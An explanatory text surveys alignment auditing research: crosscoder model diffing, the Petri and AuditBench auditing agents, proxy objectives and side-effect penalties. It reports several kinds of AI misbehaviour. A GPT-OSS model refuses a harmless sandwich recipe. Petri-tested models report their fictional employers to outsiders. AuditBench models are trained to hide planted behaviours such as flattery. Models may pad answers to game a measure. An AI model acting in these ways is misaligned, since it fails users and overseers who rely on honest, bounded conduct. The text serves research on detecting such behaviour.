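In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for features that only one of two models has. They used a *crosscoder*, a network that learns to reconstruct both models' activations from a common dictionary of features. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn features that both models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the modified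 crosscoder recovered more of the 102 but usually produced more false alarms.

The researchers then compared real models. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B they found a feature, absent from Meta's Llama 3.1, for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. Earlier research had led them to expect this, but they also found a feature they had not expected, which controls refusals over copyright in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

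Most of the features that looked unique to one model reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. Reserving even 5% of a 131,072-feature dictionary leaves more than 6,500 candidates. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend filtering them automatically, then strengthening or weakening the remaining ones to see the effect. Chance also affects which features a training run finds. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five of their runs, a feature for American exceptionalism in four, and some narrower pro-China features in only two or three.

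They suggest that such a comparison could have flagged the flattering GPT-4o update before its release, but they did not test this. They also say their method can struggle to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself, which is what many updates are.

### Agents that question a model

Some behaviour appears only in situations that everyday prompts never create. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, creates such situations for another:

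1. A researcher describes a situation. For example, an AI adviser finds a file saying that from tomorrow it must favour risky investments.
2. The auditor plays the user and simulates the files and tools. It can rewind the conversation to try a different approach.
3. A judge model scores the conversation on 36 scales, such as whether the AI deceived the user.
4. The researcher reads the conversations with the most worrying scores.

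Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. Some models reported their fictional employers to outsiders, occasionally for something harmless such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

Petri can vary a situation but is poor at inventing one, so people still have to supply the ideas. Its judge model can miss subtle problems and flag harmless behaviour. Judge models may also favour models from the same developer. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as better behaved than other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models were closer to theirs.

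In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an auditing agent discovers a hidden behaviour. They built 56 altered models with 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any guess is right.

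| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

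The agent focused on what Petri's summaries covered, much as a manager focuses on a headline metric. With the summaries, it recognized models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it recognized models that put animal welfare first in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and asked far fewer questions of its own. The honesty tool made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

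Other tools revealed behaviour that an agent would be unlikely to ask about. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found this through conversation, probably because the agent had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. One tool had the model write the user's messages, and some of these simulated users said they worked there. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

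The success rates don't count wrong guesses against the agent. If each successful run contains one right guess, only about 6% of all guesses name the planted behaviour, even with the best tool. Some of the others may describe real quirks of the original model, but an overseer who investigated all ten guesses would probably spend most of the time on false alarms. Researchers could estimate the rate of false alarms by running the same agent on unaltered models.

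An agent may do better if it is more capable or can also question the old version of a model. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. The best tools can also differ between tests. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that tools for examining a model's internals were key to solving an earlier test, but on AuditBench such tools helped less than the best prompting methods.

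### When a discovered quality becomes a target

Once a search reveals a loss, developers will want to add the lost quality to the objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, the objective initially includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality. Adding content diversity raises the final true value from 14.1 to 17.3, but community well-being, the one quality left out, still falls to zero.

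As with audits that affect training, the model may also learn to satisfy the new measure without improving, for example by padding its answers if developers reward detail. Developers can avoid this by using the measure only to decide whether to release an update. But if each bad version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries ten has about a 65% chance of passing at least one. Searching again with new prompts and different judges makes a bad version less likely to keep passing by luck.

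### Keeping everything else the same

If a system never changed anything outside its objective, nobody would need to look for damage there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot holds constant every attribute its proxy omits, and the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes, then true value rises by as much as the proxy does.

In the recommendation example, this guarantee is useless on its own. The system already uses all the available attention and screen space, so if diversity and well-being stay at 7, revenue and engagement have to stay at 1. The true value remains 16, although 20 is possible.

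The robot can reach 20 if a human also keeps changing the objective. Each time, the human includes the attribute where resources currently add the most value and the one where they add the least. Here, the robot would first give up diversity for revenue until both reach 5, raising the true value to 18, and then do the same with well-being and engagement, raising it to 20. But this human, like the one in the original protocol, must be able to observe well-being.

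Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding a large, unknown set of attributes constant is difficult. A softer rule is to penalize change. Suppose the system maximizes its proxy minus λ times the total change in all four attributes since the start:

| Penalty (λ) | Each measured attribute | Each unmeasured attribute | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.25 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 17.9 |
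| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 17.9 |
| 0.875 or more | 1 | 7 | 16 |

A weak penalty allows most of the damage, but a strong one also blocks the improvement. An overseer who can't measure the true value has no simple way to find the best strength.

### Penalizing lost options

Some changes matter more than others, and a designer who doesn't know what people value can't say which. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty that counts lost options instead, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Their penalty is

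average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

where *R* measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can reach state *s*. Suppose the agent could have reached all ten arrangements of a room if it had done nothing, but can now reach only four. If *R* is 1 for every state within reach and 0 for the rest, the penalty is 0.6.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

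adjusted reward = task reward − (λ / scale) × sum over goals of |*Q*(action) − *Q*(doing nothing)|

*Q* is how much of a goal the agent could achieve afterwards, and the scale keeps the penalty comparable between situations. The goals can be random because breaking something tends to affect many goals at once, so the designer doesn't have to know which ones people care about. The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

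Researchers tested both methods in *gridworlds*, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one, an agent that takes the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it can never move the box again. The task reward doesn't depend on the box's position, so an ordinary agent takes this path. With either penalty, the agent takes a longer path that leaves the box movable.

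The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a sushi restaurant that is penalized for differences from the starting state, so it stops a customer from eating the sushi. Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this, but an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Both methods can prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but each new comparison then starts from a world that the agent's earlier actions have already changed.

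These penalties mainly prevent losses that are hard to reverse. Suppose an AI system schedules a clinic's appointments and gradually makes them shorter. The clinic could lengthen them again next week, so it has lost hardly any options, and the penalty stays close to zero no matter how rushed the patients are.
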